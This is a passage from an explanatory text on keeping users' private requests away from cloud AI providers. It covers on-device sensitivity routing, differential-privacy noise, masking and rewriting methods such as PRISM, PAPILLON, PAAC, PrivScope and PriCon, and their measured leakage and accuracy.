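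## Deciding which requests stay on the device

The person with the blood test can use a model on their laptop for private requests and a cloud model, which gives better answers, for requests where privacy hardly matters. Software on the laptop has to identify the private requests before anything leaves, and it will sometimes be wrong.

### Sensitivity and difficulty

Routing by sensitivity starts with a detector that scores how private a request looks. Requests that score above a threshold set by the user or the developer go to the local model, and the rest go to the cloud. The detector has to run on the device, because otherwise the request would leave the device before it was scored.

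The cost-saving routers described earlier choose by difficulty instead. *Privacy Guard & Token Parsimony by Prompt and Context Handling and LLM Routing* (2026) points out that they ignore how sensitive the data in the prompt is. If the strong model is in the cloud, they send it any prompt that looks hard. Someone's question about whether their new medication could explain three abnormal test results is both hard and private, so these routers would send it to the cloud.

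How often this would happen depends on the router. In Chen's tests, RouteLLM sent medical requests to the strong model less often than other requests of similar length. But in a study by Kassem and colleagues that Chen cites, 33 of 50 health-care prompts went to the strong model, a rate that would send about two-thirds of health questions off the device.

A device can first check whether a request is sensitive, and consider its difficulty only if it isn't. But some requests are both sensitive and too hard for the local model, so the user must either accept a worse answer or give up privacy by sending the request to the cloud. Some newer systems try to avoid this choice by dividing a single request between the local and cloud models.

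### What the errors add up to

Suppose a person makes 1,000 requests, 200 of them sensitive, and the detector catches 90% of the sensitive ones and wrongly flags 10% of the rest.

| Requests | Stay on the device | Go to the cloud |
|---|---|---|
| 200 sensitive | 180 | 20 |
| 800 harmless | 80 | 720 |

Twenty sensitive requests leave the device, and the weaker model handles 80 harmless ones for no benefit. A lower threshold would let fewer sensitive requests leave but send more harmless ones to the weaker model.

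Most of the loss in answer quality would come from sensitive requests that the detector correctly kept on the device, not from the 80 false alarms. On the reasoning questions in *Intelligence per Watt*, a 14-billion-parameter local model scored 60% and the best cloud model 83%. If the gap were the same here, keeping 260 requests on the device would produce about 60 extra wrong answers, about 41 of them to the correctly kept requests. Preventing those 41 errors would take a better local model, because the detector already sorted those requests correctly.

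Misses also accumulate. If the detector catches a share c of sensitive requests and its errors are independent of each other, the chance that at least one of n sensitive requests leaves is

chance = 1 − cⁿ

For a detector that catches 96%, and a person who makes 50 sensitive requests, this is 1 − 0.96⁵⁰, or about 87%.

| Share caught | Expected to leave, out of 50 | Chance that at least one leaves |
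|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 99.5% |
| 96% | 2 | 87% |
| 99% | 0.5 | 39% |
| 99.9% | 0.05 | 5% |

Real errors are probably not independent. A detector that doesn't recognize the name of someone's clinic is likely to miss it every time. This makes the result more uneven across people, with the same detail leaving some people's devices repeatedly and nothing leaving others'.

Published accuracy figures are hard to use in this formula because they usually count identifiers, not requests. OpenAI reports that its Privacy Filter, a model that finds personal identifiers in text, caught 98.04% of them on the PII-Masking-300k benchmark. The lab report contains a name, a date of birth and a patient number. If errors were independent, a filter that had to mask all three would miss at least one about 6% of the time. A router needs to find only one of them to keep the whole request on the device, and the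 chance that it would miss all three is less than one in 100,000.

But a private request may contain no identifiers, as with the WildChat question about microdosing cannabis. A detector could find nearly every identifier in a benchmark and still let most requests of this kind leave the device.

### PRISM's three paths

*PRISM* (Zhan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system that can keep a request on the device, send it to the cloud or, if the risk is moderate, have the local and cloud models share the work.

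PRISM begins by running named-entity recognition, which finds names, places, organizations and similar items in a text. Each category of entity has a weight between 0 and 1, with a person's name weighted more heavily than a nationality. The risk score is the sum of the weights:

R = w₁ + w₂ + … + wₘ

where m is the number of entities in the prompt. PRISM also looks for a first-person pronoun or a person's name. If it finds one, it marks every entity in the prompt for protection. "Tokyo" therefore needs no protection in a geography question, but does when someone writes that they plan to travel there alone.

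A small trained classifier on the device turns the score and the marks into three probabilities, one for each path, and PRISM takes the path with the highest:

1. Low-risk prompts go to the cloud model unchanged.
2. High-risk prompts stay with the local model.
3. For prompts in between, the device replaces the marked entities at random and sends the altered text to the cloud. The cloud model returns a sketch, an outline of no more than 100 tokens, and the local model uses the sketch and the original prompt to write the answer.

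### How the random replacement works

The middle path relies on local differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much anyone can learn about a value from a randomized version of it. "Local" means that the device adds the randomness before sending anything, so the user doesn't have to trust the recipient. A method M satisfies the definition with privacy parameter ε if, for any two possible true values x and x′ and any output y,

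Pr[M(x) = y] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) = y]

When ε is 0, the true value has no effect on how likely each output is, so the output reveals nothing about it. When ε is 1, one true value can make an output at most about 2.7 times as likely as another true value would. A larger ε means less noise and weaker protection.

PRISM meets this definition with randomized response. Out of K possible values, the device keeps the true one with probability

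p = e^ε / (e^ε + K − 1)

and otherwise picks one of the others at random. With ε = 1 and ten possible clinics, it would send the real clinic 23% of the time.

PRISM does this twice for each entity, first for its category and then for its value, and divides ε between the two steps. The main experiments used a total ε of 1, with 0.3 for the category and 0.7 for the value. With five categories of 20 values each, PRISM would keep both the real category and the real value only about one time in 40. The replacements can make no sense in context. In one of the paper's examples, a traveller's request for help with a trip to Tokyo reaches the cloud as a plan to "travel solo to Emma for two days". The cloud model returns an outline with a museum or park and casual dining, and the local model, which still has the real destination, fills in real places.

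Zhan and colleagues also give a formula that assigns the category step a larger share of ε when the entity is more sensitive. This weakens protection for the category, because a larger ε means less noise, although they describe it as extra protection. The cloud provider becomes more likely to learn that a sensitive item is a name but less likely to learn which name, which may well be the better arrangement.

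### What the PRISM experiments measured

The researchers wrote or adapted 160 prompts, 40 each on travel, medical consultations, banking and general knowledge. The local models had between 1.1 and 3.8 billion parameters and ran on an RTX 3070 laptop graphics processor. The cloud models were GPT-4o and Qwen3-235B.

The PRISM paper compares its system with two baselines, one that adds noise to every token and one that adds it only to the entities that the software finds. Both send every altered prompt to the cloud and then have the local model refine the answer. GPT-4o graded the answers from 1 to 10, including some it had written.

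| Method | Time | Energy used by the device | Quality (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud only | 5.1 s | 296 J | 8.14 |
| PRISM | 7.9 s | 687 J | 6.88 |
| Local only | 17.8 s | 1,574 J | 5.09 |
| Noise on every token | 20.6 s | 1,708 J | 5.72 |
| Noise on entities only | 21.2 s | 1,771 J | 5.94 |

PRISM needs 40% to 50% of the baselines' energy and time according to the abstract, and 37% to 40% according to the results table. The energy figures leave out the data centre, so they don't show that PRISM saves energy overall. Seven of the eight model pairs tested scored between 6.9 and 7.2 for quality, and the other scored 5.3.

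PRISM's speed may come largely from sending prompts to the cloud unchanged. If the rest had each taken as long as the local-only method, the average of 7.9 seconds would mean that only 22% of prompts got any protection. The same calculation with energy gives 31%. But three-quarters of the prompts were about travel, medicine or banking. Either many of those were sent unchanged, or the sketch let the local model finish much faster than it does alone. Zhan and colleagues do not report how many prompts took each path, so both explanations remain possible.

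The PRISM experiments also did not measure leakage. Nobody attacked the altered prompts or counted how many sensitive prompts reached the cloud. The results therefore show that PRISM is faster and gives better answers than the baselines, but not that it is as private.

### Gaps in the guarantee

PRISM's mathematical guarantee covers only the entities that the software detects, and only on the middle path. If the classifier wrongly rates a prompt as low-risk, the prompt leaves the device unchanged.

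On the middle path, the guarantee doesn't apply to the words around the entities. In PRISM's medical examples, the patient's name changes but the headache and dizziness stay in the text. Zhan and colleagues themselves warn that hiding a name isn't enough. For example, an attacker could link two records because both mention the owner of a black dog. PRISM would probably leave the black dog in the text, since it is not a named entity. In the blood test request, "HbA1c" and "diabetes" might also remain.

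The guarantee also weakens as entities and requests add up. For a prompt with ten protected entities, the combined bound on what the cloud could learn is ε = 10, which allows one set of true values to make an output up to about 22,000 times as likely as another set would. Asking about the same clinic on several days also weakens the guarantee, because the real name would appear slightly more often than any other and could eventually stand out.

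### When the choice of model gives it away

A router that sorts requests by sensitivity also leaks information through its choices. The gateway's records contain the sensitivity label itself, as Chen notes, whereas records of routing by difficulty reveal a person's topics only indirectly.

In the example with 1,000 requests, an observer who knows nothing about a request would give it a 20% chance of being sensitive. That chance rises to 69% (180 of 260) if the observer learns that the request stayed on the device, and falls to under 3% if it went to the cloud. Where a request ran reveals more as the detector improves, and with a perfect detector the observer could identify every sensitive request. The observer might be an employer who manages the laptop's software, or someone on the network who can tell that a person is using the assistant while nothing goes to the cloud.

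The position paper *AVEC* (Gaikwad, 2025) proves that no fixed rule can hide what the choice between cloud and device reveals about a request. If changing one name in a request switches it from the cloud to the device, the original is certain to go to the cloud and the changed version has no chance of going there. Differential privacy limits the ratio between those two probabilities, and no finite ε allows a ratio of 1 to 0.

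AVEC, Gaikwad's proposed system, therefore applies randomized response to the decision before anyone else sees it. With two possible answers, the device reports the true one with probability e^ε / (e^ε + 1). The observer's advantage, which is the chance of correctly identifying a request that stayed minus the chance of wrongly saying so about one that left, is then

advantage ≤ (e^ε − 1) / (e^ε + 1) = tanh(ε/2)

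At ε = 1, the report is true 73% of the time and the advantage is at most 0.46. At ε = 0.5, the advantage is at most 0.24.

These limits apply to a single decision, and the values of ε add up across decisions. Over 20 requests with ε = 1 each, the total is 20 and the limit is practically 1, so it no longer protects anything. Keeping the total at 1 would leave ε = 0.05 for each request, and the device would then report the truth 51% of the time. That is little better than a coin toss, so the record would be useless for billing or audits.

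A randomized report also can't hide the routing choice from the provider, which knows whether a request arrived. To hide it, the device would have to randomize the routing itself, which at ε = 1 would send out about 48 of the 180 sensitive requests that the detector had caught. AVEC reduces the harm by randomizing identifiers in whatever it sends, but the surrounding words remain, as they do on PRISM's middle path. PRISM instead always takes the most probable path, so that chance never sends a sensitive prompt to the cloud. The user has to decide whether it matters more to hide the text or to hide the fact that some of it is private, and for most people it is surely the text.

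Gaikwad tested AVEC only in simulation. In each of 30 trials, 100 simulated users sent ten queries each, and simple rules stood in for the language models, the sensitivity scores and the local model's confidence. The high-privacy version sent about two-thirds of the queries to the cloud. The simulation shows how the accounting works but gives little evidence of how the method would perform with real users. The rule for setting each query's ε also appears to contain a mistake like PRISM's. It multiplies ε by the sensitivity score, so a more sensitive query would get less noise.

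### Perplexity's hybrid system

Perplexity, an AI search company, released a form of sensitivity routing to paying customers on September 1, 2026. Nuñez (2026) reports in *Your files stay put* that Perplexity's agent, Computer, can now divide a task between cloud models and a smaller model on the user's Mac.

In one Perplexity product, a cloud model plans the task. It gives web research and difficult reasoning to other cloud models, and gives work on private files to an agent on the Mac. MacStories contrasts this with Perplexity's Portable Computer, which starts on the device and passes work to the cloud only with the user's permission.

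A detector on the Mac, called the Privacy Gate, scans text before the app sends it to the cloud. When it flags something, the user chooses whether to keep that part of the task on the Mac or share it. Engadget's *Perplexity's Hybrid Compute splits sensitive tasks between cloud and local AI* adds that users can check the files the detector has marked to stay on the Mac, in case it has missed one. Although users make these choices, a company's administrator can set one sensitivity policy for all staff and inspect a record of what leaves each machine.

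User review works best for a short list of files at the start of a task. In one of Perplexity's demonstrations, an agent worked on a confidential financial model for about 40 minutes with no human input, and nobody can check each message in a task like that. Frequent warnings could also teach users to click "share" without reading. The detector from the earlier example would show 260 warnings in 1,000 requests, and 80 of them would be false alarms.

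Perplexity's *pplx-pii-masking* describes one such detector, a model with about 600 million parameters that marks nine types of text, including names, addresses, dates, account numbers and secrets such as passwords. Health conditions are not among the nine, but the model also gives each conversation an overall sensitivity score, which might catch a question about diabetes that contains no identifiers. It reads at most 4,096 tokens at a time, so an app would have to check a long file in pieces.

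Jon Staff, who leads Perplexity's Mac engineering, said that for work done on the Mac, "none of those tokens go to the cloud". But the cloud model needs some information about the result to continue the task, and Staff also said the company wanted to make sure that anything shared with that model was safe. In a demonstration with a lawyer, the privileged case files stayed on the Mac while, according to Perplexity, only anonymized legal questions went out. If the person with the blood test asked, without giving a name, whether a crane operator can lose their job over a diabetes diagnosis, the cloud would still receive the diagnosis and the occupation.

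These accounts rely on what Perplexity said and demonstrated. MacStories' writer had not yet tried the feature, and no known independent test has measured how much sensitive text gets past the Privacy Gate. A useful test would be to plant marked private details in realistic files, let the agent finish its tasks, and count how many appeared in the traffic to the cloud, including in summaries and search queries.

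### When the local model is unavailable

Even when a request should stay on the device, the laptop can't process it if the local model has crashed or needs more memory than the laptop has. Qwen3.6 35B-A3B, one of the local models Perplexity offers, has 35 billion parameters. At 4 bits each, they would take about 17.5 gigabytes, more than a 16-gigabyte laptop has.

When the local model is unavailable, the software can either send the request to the cloud anyway (failing open) or refuse to send it (failing closed). In the 1,000-request example, suppose the local model is unavailable 5% of the time. If the system fails open, nine of the 180 sensitive requests that the detector caught will also go to the cloud, raising the number of sensitive requests that leave the device from 20 to 29. If it fails closed, that number stays at 20, but 13 requests get no answer, including four harmless ones.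 The real difference could be larger, because long requests with files attached are more likely both to be private and to exhaust the laptop's memory.

The rule also has to cover failures of the detector. If the detector crashes or checks only the first part of a long request, a system that fails closed treats the unchecked text as sensitive. PRISM's published procedure has no step for a local model that doesn't respond. According to Cult of Mac, Perplexity's Privacy Gate can process flagged text locally, mask it, ask the user or refuse. Refusing is close to failing closed, but here it is a response to sensitive text rather than to a local model that is down.

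After refusing a request, the app could hold it until the model is available, try a smaller local model, or show the user exactly what it would send and ask for permission. The person with the blood test can wait an hour for a letter to their employer, but someone asking about chest pain can't, so an app that fails closed should still be able to display emergency advice stored on the device. The app also can't stop a frustrated user from copying the refused text, including the patient number, into an ordinary cloud chatbot.

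## Rewriting a request before it leaves the device

Instead of answering every sensitive request with its weaker model, a device can ask the cloud model for help with a version that leaves out the private details. Most methods for doing this follow the same three steps:

1. A local model rewrites the request.
2. The cloud model answers the rewritten version and never sees the original.
3. The device combines that answer with the private details.

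For the blood test, the laptop might send the cloud model a request to explain what a raised HbA1c means and to draft a polite letter asking for a few mornings off work. The name, patient number, appointment dates and complaints about the manager stay on the laptop. The laptop then uses the explanation to interpret the person's result and adds the dates to the letter. The request still reveals that someone with a job has a raised HbA1c, and the provider may know from the account who that is.

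### Rewriting in ordinary language

*PAPILLON* (Li, Raghuram and colleagues, 2024) used one local model for both the rewriting and the final combining. To test the system, the researchers built PUPA, a set of 901 real requests from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. They chose job and visa applications, financial and company matters, and quoted emails, because people include names in these. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, redacted each request, and the phrases it removed were marked as private, about three per request. The test used 237 of the 901 requests.

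Leakage here is the average share of a request's private items that still appear in the rewritten version. An AI judge assessed usefulness by comparing the final answer with the ChatGPT answer stored in WildChat. It compared each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. Contradictory verdicts counted as a tie, and a tie or a win counted as a success.

| Who answers | Success rate | Leakage |
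|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, original request | 88.2% | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini, private items blanked out | 77.2% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B on the device, no cloud | 81.5% | Nothing sent |
| PAPILLON, using both models | 85.5% | 7.5% |

The local model alone reached 81.5%, so it accounts for most of the 85.5%. Asking the cloud model added 4 points, or nine or ten requests out of 237, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance. Blanking out the private items and using only the cloud model did worse than using the local model alone.

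The result also depended on the local model's size and on tuning, in which software searched for better instructions for that model. Before tuning, PAPILLON scored 71.8% with 17.4% leakage. With a 1-billion-parameter local model, it scored 58% with 39% leakage even after tuning. The judges were also imperfect, as people agreed with the quality judge only about two-thirds of the time and with the leakage judge 86% of the time.

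Some rewrites left out information the cloud model needed. When a user wanted a text message paraphrased, PAPILLON sent the cloud model a request to paraphrase a message about a customer's clothes but didn't include the message. When another user wanted an email rewritten, PAPILLON sent a question about cheap ways to travel.

PAPILLON has done much worse in later tests by other researchers. In *Need to Know*, Huang, Cao and Yang (2026) added irrelevant personal details to medical exam questions and gave them to PAPILLON. Yuan and colleagues, who developed the masking system PAAC, adapted PAPILLON to agent tasks.

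| Test | What counts as leakage | PAPILLON's leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, PUPA | Share of marked private items | 7.5% |
| Huang and colleagues, medical questions | Rewrites with at least one unneeded detail | 47% to 63% |
| Huang and colleagues, medical questions | Share of unneeded details | 17% to 41% |
| Yuan and colleagues, agent tasks | Share of items the user's policy covers | 85% to 96% |

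The measures differ, and so do the local models. Yuan and colleagues tested PAPILLON on tasks it was not built for, using a local model half the size of Li's, and were comparing it with their own system. Still, the leakage rates vary enough that a rate from one set of requests is a poor guide to the rate for another. The blood test request contains medical details, a letter and attached files, so its leakage rate would probably be higher than 7.5%.

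### Keeping the details that the task needs

Whether a detail should leave the device depends on the task. Huang and colleagues give the example of a peanut allergy, which a cloud model needs to suggest snacks for a hike but not to write a program that renames files. The blood test request combines two tasks, an explanation and a letter. Only the explanation requires the HbA1c figure, and neither requires the complaints about the manager.

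Huang and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model to make this distinction. They built a set of 3,167 requests in which they marked the sensitive details that the task needs and those it doesn't. Most of the general requests are synthetic, 345 come from WildChat, and 950 are the medical questions. During training, a rewrite that contained any unneeded detail scored −1. Any other rewrite scored

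reward = ρ^α × min(1, e^(1 − L/L*))

where ρ is the share of needed details it kept, L is its length and L* is a target length. The exponent α is between 0 and 1, so the first few details kept earn the most. A rewrite twice the target length keeps only 37% of its score, which stops the model from padding its text in the hope of covering more of the needed details.

The trained model let an unneeded detail through in 4% of medical questions and 8% of general requests. When a 7-billion-parameter local model used the cloud's answers to these rewrites, it got 62% of the medical questions right, compared with 47% on its own. GPT-4o, the cloud model, got 79.5% when given the original questions.

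Much of that gap comes from the last step, when the local model does the combining. With the same rewrites, final accuracy was 41% with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, 62% with the 7-billion-parameter model and 67% with an 8-billion-parameter one. A small model can misinterpret a good answer or replace it with a wrong one.

The privacy result looks much weaker on a second measure. GPT-4o-mini rated 68% of the trained model's rewrites as leaking something, and 40% as containing a combination of clues that could identify a person. The figures for PAPILLON were 76% and 51%. GPT-4o-mini was given only the original and the rewrite, so it may have flagged details that the task needed.

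Presidio, a simple Microsoft tool for finding and replacing personal identifiers, also did well on the medical questions. It let an unneeded detail through in only 1.8% of them, and GPT-4o still answered 64% correctly. Most of the details the researchers had added to these questions were probably of a kind that such software recognizes. On the general requests, Presidio let an unneeded detail through 90% of the time.

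Rewriting models can also make things up. About 7% of all rewrites contained a sensitive detail that was not in the original, such as a pet Chihuahua in a question about a child who had turned pale. An invented symptom in the blood test request could lead the cloud model to the wrong explanation.

### Placeholders that software can reverse

Paraphrasing is risky for agents, because a tool needs the exact booking code or date. PAAC therefore replaces private values with labelled placeholders and leaves the rest of the text alone:

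1. The user lists what counts as private. The local model proposes which words to replace and a label for each.
2. Software checks that reversing the replacements would restore the original text. If not, it keeps only those replacements whose values really occur there. It records them in a table that stays on the device.
3. The cloud model plans the next step using the labels. To work out what remains of a bank balance after rent, for instance, it can request the subtraction of RENT from BALANCE without seeing either number.
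4. The device restores the real values and runs the tool. The local model summarizes the result, and the device masks the summary before sending it to the cloud.
5. When both models judge the task complete, or after ten steps, the local model writes the answer with the real values.

The letter to the employer suits this method. The cloud model can write that the person would like to be away on DATE_1 and DATE_2, and software can fill in the dates without a language model. The explanation is harder because the cloud model can't interpret a figure it can't see. It could describe what each range of HbA1c values means, and the laptop could then pick the range that applies. A placeholder called HBA1C_VALUE also reveals which test the person had. Yuan and colleagues accept this because the cloud model needs such labels to plan.

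The researchers tested PAAC on the airline and GAIA tasks mentioned earlier and on retail customer service tasks, with Qwen3-4B as the local model and Gemini 3 Flash in the cloud. Three models, including Gemini 3 Flash, listed the private items in each request, and software searched for those items in the text sent to the cloud. The table compares PAAC at its strictest setting with Gemini working alone on text in which software has masked a fixed list of types of private information.

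| Tasks | PAAC, no masking | PAAC, strictest masking | PAAC's leakage | Fixed-list masking | Its leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline (50) | 85% correct | 64% | 16% | 67% | 50% |
| Retail (115) | 90% correct | 59% | 16% | 28% | 52% |
| GAIA (20) | 58% correct | 32% | 20% | 23% | 15% |

PAAC leaked far less than fixed-list masking on the customer-service tasks, where the private items include order numbers and products, but slightly more on GAIA. Strict masking lowered PAAC's accuracy by 21 to 31 percentage points with this way of planning, although a version that pursued several lines of inquiry in parallel stayed at 60% on GAIA. The leakage count seems to leave out private details that first appear in a tool's results, so it might miss the patient number if an agent opened the lab report itself instead of receiving it with the request.

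PRISM's guarantee covers only the details that its software detects, and the same limit applies to any method that first finds private items and then hides them. If the detector finds a share r of the S private items in a request, then on average

items leaked ≥ (1 − r) × S

whatever the method does to the items it found. With ten items and a detector that finds 90%, at least one gets through. Yuan and colleagues confirmed this on puzzles containing people's names. A standard detector followed by masking leaked 39% of the names. The same detector followed by differential privacy, the random replacement that PRISM uses, leaked 40% to 42% at five settings of the noise. PAAC's local model found them all. On the numbers in school maths problems, however, PAAC leaked 13% and the standard detector with masking 10%.

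### Details that the assistant adds

An assistant can include facts it has stored about its user in later requests, as with ChatGPT's memory feature. *PRIVSCOPE* (Seeam, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies this in agents that run on the device but use a cloud model to find options, such as clinics. Such an agent might send the cloud model an insurance number from the user's profile or an appointment from last month's task, because either could be useful.

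PrivScope checks the message just before it leaves. Suppose the person with the blood test asks the agent to find a diabetes clinic:

1. Software splits the message into separate facts. It keeps names, contact details, insurance numbers and payment details in a table on the laptop.
2. The local model decides which of the remaining facts the search needs. A fact from an earlier task can go out only if the new request refers to it, and a fact of unknown origin never can.
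3. PrivScope makes the remaining facts less specific. A home address becomes a neighbourhood or city, and an exact date becomes a week.
4. The cloud model returns a list of clinics. The laptop sorts them by distance from the real address and checks them against the real calendar.

The developers test beforehand how specific each type of fact must be. For each kind of task, they start with the vaguest version and make it more precise until the cloud model's answers are usable.

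Seeam and colleagues tested PrivScope on 100 medical-booking requests, which a language model wrote from 50 invented sets of facts, two per set. Without protection, 17.7% of the facts in the user's stored profile reached the cloud, and with PrivScope none did. The researchers also gave the outgoing text to another model and asked it to recover the original private values. They call its success rate "re-identification risk", but it measures how many details the model recovered, not how often it named the person.

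| Measure | No protection | Presidio | PrivScope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests revealing at least one sensitive fact | 96% | 94% | 88% |
| Average share of sensitive facts revealed | 81% | 58% | 56% |
| Private values recovered by the attacking model | 64.3% | 29.3% | 23.1% |
| Usable answers from GPT-4o-mini | 87% | 73% | 82% |
| Usable answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89% | 63% | 84% |

PrivScope scores only slightly better than Presidio on privacy. Its main advantage is more usable answers, because it gives the cloud model a city where Presidio leaves a blank. Even so, GPT-4o-mini suggested only 54% of the clinics that it suggested for the unprotected request.

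Nearly nine in ten requests (88%) still revealed something sensitive. Some of this is unavoidable, since a search for a diabetes clinic has to mention diabetes or something close to it. But 92% of requests revealed at least one stored fact. None of these facts came from the user's profile, so they must have come from earlier tasks, and PrivScope is supposed to hold those facts back. The definitions are also inconsistent, because the share of requests that revealed any sensitive fact can't be smaller than the share that revealed a stored one.

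### Asking what a reader could work out

A list of forbidden details misses combinations that may identify one person, such as "crane operator", "Tuesday mornings off" and the name of a small town. In *Operationalizing the Motivated Intruder*, Grötzner and Tippe had a model look for such combinations. They wrote rules for a gateway that belongs to the user's organization, based on European privacy law, German trade-secret law and a test from British data protection guidance. The test is whether a determined person with access to public records could identify someone.

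The model estimates how many real people or projects would fit the text and changes it if the number is below five. It removes sensitive details that the task doesn't need, replaces names with consistent fictional ones, makes other details more general and, as a last resort, blanks out what remains. Then it checks the whole text again. In the blood test request, the crane operator might become an industrial worker and the town a region. The diabetes would stay, because the rules are meant to separate a condition from a person's identity, not to hide it.

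The test set had 127 prompts, 75 of them from public sources, 25 synthetic and 27 written to be difficult. The gateway neutralized 89.9% of the trade secrets that a reader could deduce only from context, compared with 3.1% for Presidio, the only baseline. For trade secrets stated outright, the figures were 97.6% and 28.8%. The failures on personal data were all in long requests for career advice, where the advice depended on the same biography that identified the user.

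The researchers got all these results using Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google cloud model, so anyone who copied their set-up would send the unprotected request to Google. They had tried running three Gemma models of up to 12 billion parameters locally on an ordinary graphics card, but these were too weak at spotting sensitive facts that only the context reveals. The study therefore shows what a local gateway could do if it had a model as good as Gemini 2.5 Pro.

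The results report a correlation of 0.985 between the amount of reasoning the model does and the delay, but the abstract describes it as a correlation between reasoning and protection. The model reasoned about twice as long on the difficult prompts and protected them less well. More reasoning may still help on any given prompt, but the study did not vary the amount to test this.

Human reviewers found that the gateway severely damaged 18% of the answers and made another 15% less precise. Presidio did somewhat worse, at 22% and 20%. The worst cases were technical, such as a user's report of error ACT_005 in a photo program. The gateway replaced the program's name with a fictional one, and because the code means something only in the original program, the cloud model could give only generic advice. Grötzner and Tippe conclude that such requests cannot be both private and useful. The HbA1c question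 has the same problem, because replacing "HbA1c" with "a blood test" would hide the condition but leave the model nothing to explain.

### When the task itself is private

The gateway renamed one project from OnionAnatomy to DarknetMediaAnalysis, which Grötzner and Tippe count as a success. The change removes the real name, but the new one describes the project's subject more plainly.

Removing details often leaves the purpose of a request visible. *Ask Without Telling* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a health authority dividing scarce medical supplies among hospitals during an outbreak. Its local model can replace every hospital name, stock level and priority with a placeholder, but the request sent to the cloud model still shows that a health authority is rationing supplies, which may be what it wants to keep secret. The blood test letter has the same weakness, since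 a request from PERSON to EMPLOYER about time off for appointments at CLINIC still shows that an employee has a health problem.

One way to hide a request is to send it with decoys, invented requests on other subjects, so that the provider has to guess which is real. Wang and colleagues' system, PriCon, instead turns the request into a different problem with the same solution. It separates the setting (hospitals in an outbreak) from the operation (dividing up a limited stock) and can disguise either or both.

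Take one type of supply, three hospitals that need 8, 5 and 7 units, and a stock of 10. The hospitals have priority weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If the harm from a shortage grows with its square, the authority wants the amounts x₁, x₂ and x₃ that minimize

0.5(8 − x₁)² + 0.3(5 − x₂)² + 0.2(7 − x₃)²

without exceeding the stock. To hide only the setting, PriCon can present this as sharing out graphics processors among computing jobs.

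To hide the operation too, PriCon turns the problem into a search for the shortest route. Each stage of the route stands for a hospital, and the position at each stage is the number of units given out so far. Moving from 0 to 6 gives the first hospital six units and adds 0.5 × (8 − 6)² = 2 to the route's length. Moving on to 8 and then to 10 gives the other two hospitals two units each and adds 2.7 and 5. The total of 9.7 is the lowest possible, so the best allocation is 6, 2 and 2. PriCon then describes the routes as links in a communications network. The cloud model explains how to find the shortest one, and the device applies the method to the real numbers and translates the result back into hospital supplies.

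Before anything leaves the device, the local model checks whether it can translate the answer back and whether the disguised version reveals the original request. If the cloud's method fails on the device, PriCon also phrases its request for help in terms of the network problem.

Wang and colleagues tested PriCon on 100 tasks in ten families, including logic puzzles, budgets and programming. They kept only tasks that none of their three local models could solve alone. DeepSeek-V4 Pro, the cloud model that helped with each task, also acted as the attacker, trying to guess the original task from everything it had received. The ranges cover the three local models.

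| What the cloud model received | Setting guessed | Operation guessed | Both guessed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task with private values removed | 93–96% | 95–99% | 93–96% |
| Real task among 5 decoys | 9–10% | 26–30% | 6–7% |
| Real task among 20 decoys | 3–8% | 18–30% | 3–4% |
| PriCon, setting disguised | 0% | 31–59% | 0% |
| PriCon, setting and operation disguised | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Picking one of 21 requests at random would find the real one about 5% of the time, so 20 decoys hid the setting about as well as they could. They hid the operation less well, possibly because some of the decoys involved the same kind of calculation. A task with 20 decoys used 11 to 13 million tokens, compared with about 2.5 million for PriCon with both parts disguised and about half a million for asking the cloud model directly.

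Every method in the test solved every task, so the tasks were too easy to show whether a disguise makes the cloud model's answers worse. The models in the local role included GPT-4o-mini, which runs on OpenAI's servers. A laptop model would have to invent the disguise and translate the answer back by itself, and the test doesn't show that it could.

### Which requests can take a disguise

PriCon works when the cloud model can solve the problem without knowing what it is about, which is often true of scheduling, budgeting, allocation and logic problems. If the person with the blood test wanted to fit six appointments around a month of meetings, the laptop could ask the cloud model to assign deliveries to time slots instead.

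Questions about facts don't meet this condition. Wang and colleagues mention questions about a medicine's effects, where the answer depends on the medicine, and suggest a local store of medical information instead. The HbA1c explanation is also a factual question, and a general reference text stored on the laptop would answer it without sending anything.

Writing tasks can be partly disguised. The cloud model could draft a letter asking for mornings off to attend a course, and the laptop could then replace the course with the real reason. A translation can't be disguised, because the cloud model needs the original text. Health questions, emails and pasted documents account for much of the personal information in real chat histories, so PriCon's near-zero figures apply to only a small part of what people send.

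### Attackers, repeated requests and delay

The attackers in these studies were mostly language models that read one text and made a guess. They could not look up public records, unlike the agent that identified a ChatGPT user from masked conversations. PriCon's attacker also had no training on disguised tasks. A provider that knew how PriCon works could collect thousands of disguised requests and learn which real problems tend to be disguised as network routing. A guess rate of zero therefore applies only to the attacker tested, and a more determined one could do better.

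The test sets are small or artificial. If an attack fails on every one of 100 independent tasks, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3%. PrivScope's requests come from only 50 sets of invented facts, all about medical bookings. PUPA contains real requests, but only from subjects where people write out names. It also doesn't count a diagnosis as leakage unless the redacting model happened to remove it.

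Most of the tests also treat each request or task separately, although the user's account links them. Suppose a town has 50,000 adults and each rewritten request contains a clue that fits one in ten of them, independently of the other clues. One request leaves 5,000 candidates, well above Grötzner and Tippe's threshold of five. Four requests leave five candidates, and a fifth will probably single out one person. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their training doesn't address such linking. Decoys may also weaken over repeated requests, because someone who asks about diabetes every week repeats the real subject while the invented ones change.

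Rewriting also takes time. PrivScope added 3.1 seconds on a MacBook with a 3-billion-parameter model, and up to 9.7 seconds with another small model that wrote longer messages. Grötzner and Tippe's gateway took 14 seconds on average and 48 at worst, even with a data-centre model.

At the laptop speeds given earlier, reading the 2,000-token blood test request and writing a 200-token version takes about 4 seconds. The cloud model then takes 6 seconds to write 300 tokens, and the laptop takes nearly 6 more to read everything and write the final answer. By this rough estimate, the person waits 16 seconds, compared with 5.4 if the laptop answers alone.

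## Servers built so that their operator cannot read requests

Rewriting a request can hide a name from a cloud model, but not the HbA1c figure that the model has to explain. With confidential computing, the laptop sends the whole request unaltered to a server whose processor is meant to stop the server's operator from reading it. Under zero data retention, the provider can read the request but promises not to store it.

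### How a device checks a server first

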